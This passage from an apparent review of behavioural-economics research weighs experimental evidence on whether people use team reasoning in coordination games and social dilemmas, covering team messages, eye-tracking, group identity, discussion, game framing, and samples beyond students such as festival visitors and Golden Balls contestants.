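Colman, Pulford and Rose accepted in their reply that this kind of reasoning might explain their results, but objected that it fails in simple games where players must do different things to reach the best outcome. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2013) likewise treat social projection as explaining coordination only in symmetric games.

For example, suppose two people each choose A or B. They get 3 each if the first chooses A and the second chooses B, 2 each if they do the reverse, and 1 each if they choose the same letter. It seems obvious that the first should choose A and the second B, and a team reasoner finds this at once by comparing the four combinations. But a player who expects the other to match whichever letter they choose expects to get 1 either way, so they have no reason to prefer one letter.

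Krueger could answer that people project their way of thinking rather than the letter they choose. The first player would then expect the second to look for the best outcome too, and would choose A. This preserves the projection theory, but people would now be projecting a search for the best combination, which is most of what team reasoning is. The two theories would then disagree mainly about why each player expects the other to search for it too.

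Krueger also complained, more generally, that team reasoning is a disguised return of the "group mind fallacy", the idea that a group can think. This seems unfair to the version described at the start, in which every premise and conclusion belongs to an individual, who judges outcomes by how good they are for the group. Why people adopt that standard is still a fair question, and their choices alone are poor evidence about it. Karpus and Gold wrote in 2016 that no experiment they had reviewed was designed to test how people come to reason as a team, or what part assurance plays. They suggested asking players to explain their choices.

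### What players write to a partner

People who explain a choice afterwards may invent a reason, or may not bother to explain if they gain nothing by it. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski dealt with both problems in 2014 by putting players in teams of two. Each member suggests a choice and writes a message to persuade the other, before seeing the other's suggestion or message. Both members then make a final decision, and the computer picks one of these decisions for the team. The message is the only way to influence a partner's decision, so players have a reason to give their best argument.

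Van Elten and Penczynski used this method with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. Each team had to coordinate with another team in eight games based on those of Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich. In four games, the teams chose between X and Y, and in the other four they chose one of three slices of a pie. Players saw their partners' messages only after writing their own for all eight games.

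Three assistants classified the 851 messages that weren't blank. They counted a message as team reasoning if the writer was looking for a rule that would let both teams coordinate by following it, such as choosing the option that comes first. They judged separately how many steps of level-k reasoning each message contained, so a message could contain both kinds of reasoning. The table's third column gives the share of messages with team reasoning, and the fourth gives the share that clearly contained at least one step of level-k reasoning. The last column gives the chance that two randomly matched players from opposing teams would have suggested the same option.

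| Options | Payoffs for matching on each option | Team argument | Level-k argument | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 5, 5 or 5, 5 | 47% | 27% | 93% |
| X or Y | 5, 5.1 or 5.1, 5 | 9% | 62% | 49% |
| X or Y | 5, 6 or 6, 5 | 14% | 63% | 49% |
| X or Y | 5, 10 or 10, 5 | 9% | 65% | 50% |
| Pie slices | 5, 5 for all three | 64% | 27% | 44% |
| Pie slices | 6, 6 or 6, 6 or 5, 5 | 52% | 32% | 43% |
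| Pie slices | 5, 6 or 6, 5 or 6, 5 | 47% | 48% | 40% |
| Pie slices | 6, 7 or 7, 6 or 7, 5 | 51% | 59% | 37% |

In the first two rows, the difference between 5 and 5.1 was worth only 4 euro cents to each player, but it cut the share of team arguments from 47 to 9 percent and the chance of matching by almost half. Making the difference 50 times larger had little further effect.

The messages also show how players reasoned when the label X no longer helped them coordinate. In the three games with unequal payoffs for X and Y, the assistants found 275 messages that might contain at least one step of level-k reasoning. In 78 percent of these, the writers assumed that a naive player would go for their own larger payoff, and in none did they assume the smaller one. Crawford and co-authors had proposed this starting point to explain their players' failure to coordinate, and the messages are more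 direct evidence for it than the choices were.

In the pie games, about half of the messages contained a team argument even when the payoffs were unequal, although the arguments changed. In the last game, 40 of the 55 team arguments involved ruling out an option because another was at least as good for both sides and better for one. For instance, the slice worth 7 and 5 is worse than the one worth 7 and 6. This still left two slices to choose between. In this experiment, unequal payoffs stopped people from looking for a joint solution mainly when there were only two options and each favoured a different side.

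Players who looked for a joint solution didn't always find one. Team arguments were most common in the pie game with three equal payoffs, but players had only a 44 percent chance of matching. Just over half chose the slice with the odd colour. Most of the others chose the slice on the left, which the experimenters had marked with a dollar sign.

Even so, these messages are weak evidence that people identified with a group. A player who writes that both teams will probably choose X because it comes first may be looking for a rule for everyone to follow, or may just be predicting what the others will do. The assistants judged that 155 of the 209 messages that used a label to coordinate could contain one step of level-k reasoning, and another 23 could contain two. Van Elten and Penczynski found only two messages whose writers might have moved from asking what the others would do to asking "What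 should we do?". They concluded that the games produced little group identification.

The method may have contributed to this. Each player wrote to a teammate and needed to coordinate with "the other team". A player who thought in terms of "we" would naturally have meant the two people on their own team, whereas the theory is about all four players. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people look for a way to coordinate than of whose interests they have in mind.

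The classification also involved a good deal of judgement. The first two assistants initially agreed on 60 percent of their decisions, and on 82 percent after seeing each other's answers. Between 21 and 30 percent of players left the message blank in any one game, though those who wrote messages made much the same choices as everyone else.

### Does writing a message change how people think?

Having to persuade a partner could make people think harder than they would alone. In *Does communicating within a team influence individuals' reasoning and decisions?*, Arad, Grubiak and Penczynski (2022) tested this with 750 students in England. Some made their decisions alone. Others were in teams that had no communication, teams whose members could send a suggested choice, or teams whose members could send a suggested choice with a message. Everyone guessed the colours of cards, divided troops among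 battlefields and bid in an auction.

Arad and colleagues found that neither belonging to a team nor writing a message systematically affected what people first suggested. In the card task, for example, the best strategy was to guess green every time, and people who had to write a message did this no more consistently than people who decided alone (*p* = 0.82). Reading a partner's message did improve their final guesses. The finding about first suggestions supports van Elten and Penczynski's use of first suggestions and messages as evidence of individual reasoning. But none of the tasks was a coordination game, and Arad and colleagues measured how sophisticated the decisions were, not whether having a teammate changes whom people think of as "we".

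A recent replication, *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), also supports the method. In it, 72 students played the game that Burchardi and Penczynski first used, in which players try to guess two thirds of the average of everyone's numbers. The evidence is limited because only 35 messages revealed what the writer thought a naive player would choose. But the average of these was 57.6, close to the original 55.3 and consistent with what the naive players in the experiment suggested.

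In a second game, players picked one of ten boxes containing between 11 and 20 points, and won a bonus if their box was immediately to the left of their opponent's. Only 12 of the 31 players classified as naive suggested the 20, which researchers usually assume a naive player would take, and the other players' beliefs about naive players didn't match what those players did. Messages can apparently show what people believe about naive players even when those beliefs are wrong. So in the coordination games, the 78 percent who assumed that a naive player would go for the larger payoff were describing where their own reasoning started, and not necessarily how anyone behaves.

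### Where players look

Eye-tracking records which payoffs a player looks at before choosing, and in what order, so players don't have to explain their reasoning. A level-1 player needs only their own payoffs, while a player trying to predict a strategic partner also has to compare the partner's payoffs. A player looking for the best outcome for the pair will usually want to look at both payoffs in one cell before moving to another.

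In a 2016 study, Giovanna Devetag, Sibilla Di Guida and Luca Polonio recorded people's eye movements during a series of one-shot games. Most participants looked at only part of the payoff table. Many ignored the other player's payoffs or looked at them only in particular cells. Eye movements correlated with choices, and the researchers concluded that people tend to simplify a game and then make the best reply to the simplified version.

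People who never look at their partner's payoffs can't be considering the partner's interests, unless they have noticed that the game is symmetrical and can work those payoffs out from their own. This makes it harder to believe that most players search fully for the best combination, and it is equally a problem for theories in which players carefully trade off their own earnings against someone else's. Ignoring the partner's payoffs is consistent with the large share of level-1 choices in Colman and colleagues' bigger games.

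Eye movements are less useful for distinguishing team reasoning from social preferences. Someone who adds the two payoffs in a cell to find what is best for "us" looks at the same numbers as someone who compares them to see whether the division is fair. A player drawn to a cell by its high, equal payoffs might then ask how the pair could reach it, or might choose the action that could lead there without thinking about the partner.

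## Does feeling part of a group make people choose for it?

Team reasoning is supposed to begin with group identification. If so, making players feel more like members of a group should lead more of them to make the group-optimal choice. In Bacharach's model, it would raise ω, the chance that a player identifies with the group. Experimenters can test this by changing how people see the other players while keeping the payoffs the same. But people may also like fellow members more, or expect more cooperation from them, and either could raise cooperation without any team reasoning.

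In 1984, Kramer and Brewer published three experiments in which people drew on a shared resource. The first two used social categories people already belonged to, and the third varied whether group members shared a common fate. People held back most when the experimenters drew attention to a shared identity and feedback showed that the resource was running out. Even a minimal shared identity seemed to be enough to make people hold back. But players who can watch a resource shrink may also hold back to preserve it for themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about one-shot games.

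### Ten minutes of talk

Robyn Dawes, Alphons van de Kragt and John Orbell came closer to a one-shot test in a series of experiments with more than 1,000 students and townspeople. *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989) describes the procedure. Strangers each received a note worth about $5 and decided once, in secret, whether to keep it or give it to the group. Before choosing, they had to show that they understood the payoffs. They left one at a time so that nobody could reward or punish anyone afterwards.

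In one game, all nine members of a group received a $10 bonus if at least five of them gave. Some groups first had up to ten minutes to discuss the problem. Discussion raised the share who gave from 47 to 84 percent. All ten groups that talked earned the bonus, compared with six of the ten that didn't.

Giving can be selfish in this game, because a player who expects exactly four others to give can turn $5 into $10, but few people seem to have given for this reason. After a discussion, only 8 percent of the givers expected their own gift to be decisive, while nearly 90 percent expected at least five others to give anyway.

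Giving more than the five gifts needed makes some sense as a joint plan, even though a sixth gift costs $5 and benefits nobody. These groups learned how many gifts they needed only after the discussion, so they couldn't agree on which five people should give. If all nine players follow the same rule and choose independently, their expected total earnings are highest when each gives with a probability of about 79 percent. Each giver can then be 93 percent sure that at least five others will give. The actual rate of 84 percent was close to the 79 percent, although there is no sign that any player calculated it.

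Another version removed the selfish reason to give. The experimenters drew lots to choose five of the nine members, and only these five could give. Each one's bonus depended only on whether the other four all gave, so keeping the note always paid $5 more. Without discussion, 28 percent gave, compared with 96 percent (24 of 25) after a discussion. The effect is very large, but these 25 people took part in only five discussions, so one persuasive speaker could have swayed a fifth of them.

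Talking also helped when players needed only assurance that the others would give. In groups of five where everyone had to give for anyone to get the bonus, giving was in a player's own interest if they were at least moderately confident in the others. Without discussion, only 64 percent gave, and none of the five groups earned the bonus. After a discussion, five people drawn from a group of nine faced the same decision, and all five gave in each of the 11 groups.

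### Giving to the people in the other room

If discussion simply reminds people to be good, it should make them more generous to everyone, including people they haven't talked to. Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes tested this in 1988 by dividing 14 people at random into two groups of seven, in separate rooms. Each person could either keep $6 or give it up so that six other people received $2 each. If everyone gave, everyone would end up with $12.

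In half of the sessions, people at first believed that their gifts would go to their own group, and in the other half, to the group in the other room. Three minutes before the decision, after any discussion had ended, the experimenters reversed the destination in half of the sessions of each kind. Each percentage in the table comes from eight groups of seven people.

| First belief about who would benefit | Who actually benefited | Gave without discussion | Gave after discussion |
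|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | Own group | 38% | 79% |
| Own group | Other group | 30% | 59% |
| Other group | Own group | 45% | 32% |
| Other group | Other group | 20% | 29% |

Every gift turned $6 into $12, so people who cared only about the total should have given equally often whichever group they had in mind. After a discussion, 79 percent gave when they had their own group in mind from start to finish, compared with 29 percent when they had the other group in mind, a gap that a general appeal to conscience can't explain.

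Caporael and colleagues conclude that discussion increases giving only to one's own group, because it triggers a bias in favour of fellow members. The two middle rows don't fit this well. People who had discussed helping their own group, and then learned that the money would go to the other group, still gave 59 percent of the time, about twice the rate among people in the same position who hadn't talked. People who had discussed helping the other group, and then learned that their own group would benefit, gave only 32 percent of the time, less often than the groups that never talked.

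What people discussed seems to have mattered more than who received the money. A group that expected to benefit from its own gifts had good reason to agree that everyone should give, and many people may have kept to the agreement after their gifts no longer benefited the group. If ten minutes of conversation had bonded the seven people in a room, those who had not expected to be able to help each other should have been glad to do so once they could.

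### Identity or promises?

Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues that communication works by activating social norms, not by strengthening group identity. A norm of keeping one's word is the obvious candidate. In 1988, Orbell and co-authors reported that promises were associated with higher cooperation only in groups where everyone had promised. In an earlier experiment, groups used their discussion to decide who would give. Of these givers, 70 percent gave "the group's decision" as their reason, and only 2 percent mentioned ideals such as justice or charity.

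A team reasoner might give the same explanation, since the theory describes people doing their part in a group's decision. Ten minutes of talking can at once create a sense of "we", produce a plan and assure each member that the others will follow it. To separate these effects, experimenters need groups whose members feel part of a group but haven't made any agreement about the game.

*Encouraging cooperation* reports an attempt to increase cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by having people discuss something unrelated beforehand. Sorting people into arbitrary categories created some solidarity but had a relatively weak effect on cooperation. Discussing an unrelated coordination task with real consequences increased cooperation, which the researchers attribute to cooperative norms. Discussion can therefore increase cooperation even when nobody has promised anything about the dilemma.

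*Beyond Colors* (Di Bartolomeo, Papa and Pelloni, 2025) used a more meaningful distinction, between Italian and non-Italian citizens at a university. Communication didn't significantly increase cooperation or reduce favouritism towards fellow citizens, but cooperation was higher when two players exchanged promises. Those players may have been people who would have cooperated anyway, so the promises may not explain the whole difference. Still, agreements probably account for most of the large discussion effects. In the one-shot games that make up most of this literature, players can't make agreements, so any effect of identity has to come from membership alone.

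### Strangers with the same label

In the 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and co-authors found that people favour members of their own group even when the group is almost meaningless. The researchers told participants, for instance, that they were in a group that preferred the painter Klee to Kandinsky. When these participants divided money between two people they had never met, they gave more to the one in their own group. Psychologists call this the minimal group method.

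Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li used the same two painters in 2009. Group members first helped each other identify paintings in an online chat, then divided money and played two-person games with members of their own or the other group. When matched with someone from their own group, people showed 47 percent more charity (concern for the other person when they themselves were ahead) and 93 percent less envy when they were behind. They were also 19 percent more likely to reward good behaviour and 13 percent less likely to punish bad behaviour. They more often chose the action that gave the highest total payoff.

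These large changes in social preferences could raise cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma without any team reasoning. Group labels are therefore a poor way to test for team reasoning in that game.

A meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014) suggests that kindness only partly explains why people favor their own group. Across 212 comparisons, people cooperated more with their own group than with outsiders by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.32). The difference was 0.42 in games where the players' earnings depended on each other's choices, and 0.19 in games such as the dictator game, where one player decides alone. If membership only made people kinder, the difference should be about the same in both kinds of game. However, the two figures come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

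Francesco Guala, Luigi Mittone and Matteo Ploner tested the role of expectations more directly in 2013, using a prisoner's dilemma with several levels of cooperation. In some pairs, it was common knowledge that both players belonged to the same group. In others, only one player knew. A person who simply cares more about fellow members should cooperate more in both cases. But membership consistently increased cooperation only when it was common knowledge, and had no systematic effect when one player was unaware of it. (One of the three methods the researchers tried for creating a group identity also failed to work.)

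This is good evidence against the idea that people are just nicer to members of their own group. But optimism about the partner can't explain the result alone, because a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma defects whatever they expect. Players must also have some other motive for their optimism to act on, such as reciprocity, a dislike of unequal payoffs or team reasoning. Sugden's theory predicts the result, since a player whose partner doesn't know about the shared group has less assurance that the partner will think as a member. Bacharach's theory can predict it too, if the player thinks that an unaware partner is less likely to identify with the group.

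Researchers disagree about whether expectations matter. *Cooperating if one's Goals are Collective-Based* (2007) reports that identification increased cooperation through people's sense of a collective self, not through their expectations. Identification also had a larger effect on people with selfish social values than on prosocial people, as one would expect if members adopt the group's goals as their own. However, the evidence for the causal path through the collective self is a correlation between people's answers and their choices. Guala and co-authors ran a stronger test by changing what players knew about each other.

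Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, studied games in which a team's success depends on the member who contributes least. Close-knit groups were more likely to reach outcomes that were better for everyone, and the researchers identify beliefs about the others, not social preferences, as a primary reason. In such a game, even a selfish player should contribute more if the others will, so expectations alone can raise contributions.

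### Feeling close to a partner

Kindness can't explain why people choose the pair's best outcome in games like Hi-Lo, so if identifying with a group helped them find it, that would be much clearer evidence of team reasoning. James Thom, Uzma Afzal and Natalie Gold looked for this effect in *Testing team reasoning*, using sets of cards like the three 10s and a 9 described earlier.

The first experiment took place online with 632 British and American students. Half of them did several tasks meant to create a feeling of "we". They counted words like "we" and "our" in a short text, and they shared a lottery that could treble both players' winnings. They also learned that their partner had the same nationality and the same preference in the 2016 US presidential race. The other half counted words like "they", had separate lotteries and learned nothing about their partner. After playing ten games,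 everyone chose from a series of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the other player.

The tasks had no detectable effect. On a seven-point scale, closeness averaged 3.28 in the first half and 3.12 in the second (*p* = 0.15). The number of choices consistent with team reasoning was nearly the same, at 4.82 and 4.94 out of ten. Thom and colleagues note that such priming tasks have a poor record in replications, and that any feeling of closeness may have faded before they measured it. Because the tasks didn't change closeness, this comparison can't show whether a change in closeness would have affected choices.

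Players who felt closer to their partner chose more in line with team reasoning, but the correlation was only 0.18, so closeness accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in these choices. Players rated closeness after the games, so looking for an answer that suited both of them may have made them feel closer. Adjusting for how similar players thought their partner was to them reduced the correlation only to 0.13, so perceived similarity doesn't explain much of the link. This counts somewhat against social projection. So does the finding that the "we" tasks made partners seem more similar without changing players' choices.

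In the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory with a friend. Some played 20 games with that friend and others played with a stranger.

| | With a friend | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Average closeness | 4.53 | 2.20 |
| Average choices consistent with team reasoning, out of 20 | 10.04 | 9.63 |
| Correlation between closeness and these choices | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Share in the "team reasoning" cluster | 21% | 46% |

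This time friends were much closer than strangers, yet the two groups made almost the same number of team choices on average (*p* = 0.50). Thom and colleagues suggest that friends didn't need team reasoning because they tried to predict each other instead. Friends' choices did depend on what they thought their partner was trying to achieve, but they were no better than strangers at judging this and didn't earn more.

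The last row of the table comes from a statistical method that clusters players who made similar choices. The row seems to show that friends used team reasoning less than half as often as strangers, which is hard to reconcile with their almost identical average scores. But the researchers clustered friends and strangers separately, so the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

Friendship may be the wrong kind of closeness, since two friends can be very fond of each other and still each see a card game as a problem for "me". Even so, the theory would have more support if doubling people's sense of closeness had made some difference. The only support for it here is a small correlation among strangers, which appeared in both experiments.

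### Passing the ball

Another way to encourage team reasoning is to give players an obvious shared goal. Graf Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Team reasoning—Experimental evidence on cooperation from centipede games*, with 323 students who each played once on their smartphones in a lecture hall.

In the ordinary version, the first player could take €8 and leave €2 for the second, or pass. Each pass doubled the total and let the other player take the larger share. If both players passed on both of their turns, the first ended up with €128 and the second with €32.

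The second version replaced the growing sums with a growing chance of success. Success paid €160 to the player who took and €40 to the other, and each pass doubled its probability, which started at 5 percent and could reach 80 percent. A third version used the same numbers but described the players as two footballers who could shoot or pass to each other to get nearer the goal. Average payoffs were the same in all three versions.

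| Version | Average passes by first player (of 2) | Average passes by second player (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of money | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| Shared chance of success | 1.74 | 1.27 |
| Football | 1.95 | 1.81 |

The second player makes the final decision and can no longer gain from anything the first player does. Passing at that turn lowers the second player's average payoff from €64 to €32 and raises the first player's from €16 to €128. In the football version, second players passed an average of 1.81 times. All of them passed at their first turn, so 81 percent also passed at the final turn. In the ordinary version, they passed an average of 0.89 times, so at most 45 percent can have passed at both turns. More optimistic expectations about the first player can't explain why so many second players in the football version passed at the final turn.

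The change from sums of money to a shared chance is harder to interpret, because it also changes the risks. Suppose a player's satisfaction grows with the square root of their winnings. For this player, an 80 percent chance of €40 is as good as a 40 percent chance of €160, so they lose nothing by making the final pass. In the ordinary version, the same player would have to give up a sure €64 for a sure €32 to make that pass. Risk aversion alone could therefore make people pass more often when the payoffs are chances. In the experiment, people's own ratings of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices, but such ratings are a rough measure.

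The football version is best compared with the shared-chance version, because the two differ only in their description. The difference in choices was large, but the researchers gave each version to a separate block of seats. If friends sat together, or keener students sat near the front, the blocks may have differed before the experiment.

Graf Lambsdorff and colleagues think that team reasoning is the best explanation, but they also consider whether players were following a social norm. Everyone knows that a good footballer passes to a better-placed team-mate, and a player can follow that rule without thinking about what is best for the pair. People in the football version agreed more strongly that individuals should subordinate themselves to the good of the community, but this attitude didn't predict how often they passed. However, that statement is too broad to be a good measure of a norm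 about passing the ball.

Kindness alone would also be enough to explain passing at the final turn. The second player gives up €32 on average so that the first can gain €112, which is worth doing for anyone who values a euro for a team-mate at more than about 29 cents of their own. Calling someone a team-mate might well make people value that person's money this much. The researchers also ran the football version with 134 people in Bavarian beer gardens during the 2014 World Cup, but they ran no ordinary version there for comparison. Of those who reached the final turn, 60 percent passed.

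### Which group do people serve?

So far, the group has mostly been everyone playing the game. But players can also belong to a group that includes only some of the people affected, and identifying more strongly with it may make them less cooperative. Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini showed this in 2007, using the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. Minimal groups had little effect by themselves, but membership affected choices when the rest of a player's group watched the decision and shared in the earnings.

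Players with their own group in the audience became more aggressive towards an opponent from the other group, and the opponents tended to give way. This helped the pair to coordinate in the Battle of the Sexes but lowered their joint earnings in the prisoner's dilemma. These players may have been trying to do what was best for their own group rather than for the pair.

In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv examined the conflict between groups more closely. They put people into two groups of three and gave each person tokens to keep or put into either of two pools. Players got 2 units for each token they kept. Each token in either pool paid 1 unit to every member of the player's own group, and each token in the second pool also took 1 unit from every member of the other group.

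| Use of one token | Player gets | Player's group gets | Other group gets | All six get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First pool | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Second pool | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Participants contributed almost entirely to the first pool. When group members could talk beforehand, they gave more to their own group but did not increase the harm they did to the other group.

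Someone who wants only the highest payoff for their own three-person group has no reason to prefer one pool to the other. People's strong preference for the first pool therefore suggests that they cared at least a little about outsiders. It also means that most did not want to beat the other group, since the second pool would have put them further ahead at no extra cost. Choosing the first pool, which is best for all six players together, doesn't show that people thought of all six as "us", because anyone who wanted to help their own group without needlessly harming the other would have made the same choice.

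It is less clear what people do when they can't help their group without hurting another. Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018), in *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*, found that people are less willing to cooperate with their own group when doing so harms another. According to Weisel and Zultan, players in a conflict between groups do what is good for their group when they think the group is under threat, but hold back their contributions when they feel personally threatened.

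### What's in a name?

The name of a game can affect cooperation even when the experimenter says nothing about groups. In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds, calling it either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game. In the first round, about two thirds cooperated in the Community Game and about one third in the Wall Street Game. People who knew the players expected the name to matter much less. They had also picked out some players as likely cooperators and others as likely defectors, but these reputations didn't predict who cooperated.

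Like the stories in Colman and colleagues' 2008 experiment, a game's name could change how much people care about their partner, what they expect the partner to do, or whether they think of the two of them as a team. In 2012, Tore Ellingsen and co-authors tried to separate the first two possibilities. People played a prisoner's dilemma once, and again they cooperated more when it was called the Community Game than when it was called the Stock Market Game. The name made no difference when only one of the two players could control their own action, or when the players moved one after the other.

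If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, it should have increased cooperation in these cases too. Ellingsen and co-authors conclude that the name changes people's beliefs about each other, not their preferences. Those beliefs can affect choices only if at least some players are already willing to cooperate with someone they expect to do the same.

Team reasoning offers another interpretation. A name that prompts players to ask "what should we do?" might have no effect when only one of them has a choice, because there is no joint plan to carry out. This explanation works less well when the players take turns, because the first can begin a joint plan and the second can complete it. A name that encouraged team reasoning should therefore have made some difference there.

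## Do the results hold for other people, higher stakes and other countries?

Most participants in these experiments were students at a few European and American universities, playing for small sums. Colman and colleagues' participants, for instance, were mostly undergraduates, and won an average of about £16 each. Using students is normal in experimental economics. Belot, Duch and Miller (2015), in *A comprehensive comparison of students and non-students in classic experimental games*, cite a check of 60 laboratory papers in leading journals, all but four of which had used students.

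Researchers have studied cooperation in general among many kinds of people, including office workers, television contestants and members of small-scale societies. They have tested team reasoning on a much narrower range of people, because those tests need specially designed games that have mostly been run at universities. However, Graf Lambsdorff and colleagues took their football game to Bavarian beer gardens, where most of the players who reached the final turn passed, as most of the students had.

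### Students and other adults

Belot and colleagues had 63 students and 65 non-students play the same games in Oxford. They recruited the non-students through local shops, pubs, newspapers and the university's non-academic staff. In the trust game, one player could keep £10 or send it to a partner, who then received £30 and could keep it all or split it equally. In the public goods game, each member of a four-person group had 20 tokens, and every token put in the pot paid 0.4 to each member. In the guessing game, the player closest to two thirds of the average guess won £20.

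| | Students | Non-students |
|---|---|---|
| Gave nothing in a dictator game | 57% | 17% |
| Average share given in a dictator game | 16% | 35% |
| Sent the £10 in the trust game | 35% | 82% |
| Would split the £30 | 56% | 87% |
| Gave nothing in the first public goods round | 24% | 9% |
| Average first contribution (of 20 tokens) | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| Reasoned at least one step in the guessing game | 56% | 32% |

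The students were much less generous and trusting, but they contributed almost as much to the public good. The difference in average contributions could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.32). Students were 15 percentage points more likely to contribute nothing. Adjusting for scores on a short intelligence test reduced that gap to 10 points, which was no longer statistically significant, but with only 128 participants, this doesn't show the gap had disappeared.

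The students did not contribute much less to the public good than the other adults. They should have if people contributed only because they liked giving money to strangers. The students may also have cared about the gain to the group or expected others to contribute. Or they may have been confused, since participants understood this game least well.

The Oxford students may have been unusually distrustful. Belot and colleagues mention a very similar trust game in which 73 percent of students sent the money, about twice the share in Oxford. They suggest the Oxford students trusted less because they had never taken part in an experiment. In a one-shot public goods game that Simon Gächter and co-authors reported in 2004, the gap between students and non-students was again small. Students contributed an average of 8.8 tokens out of 20, and non-students contributed 10.2.

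Other evidence suggests that students behave much like other people. *Is there a link between endowment inequality and deception?* cites a review of 13 papers that found no systematic qualitative difference between students and non-students. According to *Religious Pro-Sociality?*, which reports games that interviewers ran with 766 Spaniards at home, students who volunteer for experiments seem to have much the same social preferences on average as the general population, although a representative sample should show more variety. Where the studies do find a difference in cooperation, students usually cooperate less, so student samples are more likely to understate cooperation than to exaggerate it.

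Students may not be a good guide to how other people reason. In the guessing game, non-students guessed 46 on average, close to the 50 expected from random choice, while students averaged 38. Much of the difference in reasoning seems related to age, because the gap between the two groups in the share who reasoned at least one step fell from 23 to 6 percentage points after adjusting for age and test scores. The proportion of level-1 players among undergraduates may therefore not apply to older people.

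### Types of player at a games fair

Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, recruited 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, with an average age of 31. Each played 13 to 18 rounds on a tablet, with a new anonymous partner and usually new payoffs each time. They saw the result after every round, and their points earned them tickets in a lottery for four €50 shopping coupons.

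Two cooperators always got 10 points each, and two defectors got 5 each. The payoff to a lone defector ranged from 5 to 15, and the payoff to a lone cooperator from 0 to 10. These two payoffs determined whether the game was a prisoner's dilemma, a Stag Hunt, a game of Chicken or a "harmony game", in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does.

People cooperated 29 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas, near the bottom of the usual laboratory range. They cooperated 40 percent of the time in Chicken, 46 percent in the Stag Hunts and 80 percent in the harmony games. A computer then grouped people with similar cooperation rates across the four games, without using predefined types.

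| Type | Share of players | When they typically cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | In harmony games, if a lone cooperator would not fall behind |
| Pessimist | 21% | In harmony games and Chicken |
| Optimist | 20% | In harmony games and Stag Hunts |
| Trustful | 17% | Almost always |
| Undefined | 12% | About half the time in every game |

The envious players turned down some outcomes that were best for both players. Suppose each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 9 and a lone cooperator gets 6. A player then gets 1 point more by cooperating, whatever the partner does. But a lone cooperator ends up 3 points behind the defector, and envious players tended to defect to avoid this.

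Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues suggest that the optimists might be team reasoners, because they aimed for the best joint outcome in the Stag Hunts. Their choices in the prisoner's dilemmas make this doubtful. In those games, two cooperators earned 20 points together, while a cooperator and a defector earned at most 19. A team reasoner who wanted the highest total should therefore have cooperated, but the optimists defected. The trustful players fit this kind of team reasoning better, though they could equally have been altruists.

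The optimists fit Sugden's version better. In a Stag Hunt, a partner gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, which could provide some assurance that the partner will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, the partner always gains by defecting. But a selfish player who expects others to cooperate would make the same choices as an optimist. So would someone who goes for the largest possible payoff, which is how Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues mainly interpret this group.

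The individual classifications also rest on only about 15 decisions per person, or fewer than four in each kind of game, so one or two careless choices could put someone in the wrong group. The overall pattern is more reliable, since the same five groups appeared when the researchers left out up to 55 percent of the players, and no clear groups appeared when they shuffled the choices among people.

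### Playing for thousands of pounds

People might cooperate in experiments only because little money is at stake. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) examines choices over larger sums in 287 episodes of *Golden Balls*, a British television game show. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both chose to split, they got half each. If only one chose to steal, that person took everything, and if both did, they got nothing. The average jackpot was £13,416, the median was £4,300 and the largest was £100,150.

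Of the 574 contestants, 52.8 percent chose to split. The share was 73.4 percent among those playing for up to £500 and fell to around 45 percent as the jackpots grew. It seems to have stayed about the same for all jackpots above £1,500, even those worth tens of thousands of pounds.

The show is a good test of how the size of the prize affects cooperation because the jackpot depended largely on a random draw. In two earlier shows, one American and one Dutch, contestants built up the prize by answering trivia questions, so people who played for large prizes may have differed from the rest. Cooperation hardly varied with the prize in the American show, but there was some evidence that it rose with the prize in the Dutch one.

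The high cooperation rate for small jackpots is puzzling, since £500 is much more than people usually play for in a laboratory. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts", because contestants who had hoped for thousands of pounds regarded a few hundred as trivial. They tested this using the largest jackpot that had been possible earlier in the same episode. In the early episodes, doubling this figure raised the chance of splitting by about 12 percentage points for a given actual jackpot. The effect faded in later episodes, perhaps because contestants had watched the show and knew better what a normal jackpot was. If people judge sums by comparison, one can't predict how they will behave for £10,000 by extending a trend from £1 to £10.

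*Golden Balls* also differs from a laboratory dilemma in other ways. The contestants had already played several rounds together, could make promises before choosing and knew that a television audience would see their choices. They may have split to avoid looking greedy, or stolen to avoid looking foolish. If the other person steals, a player gets nothing whether they split or steal, whereas cooperating with a defector in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma costs the cooperator money.

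For the same reason, the show is poor evidence that contestants want the highest total. The pair takes home the whole jackpot unless both steal, so a contestant who cares only about the total should split if they expect the other to steal, but has no reason to split if they expect the other to split. Anyone who split while confident that their opponent would too must have had another motive, such as fairness, keeping a promise or looking good on television.

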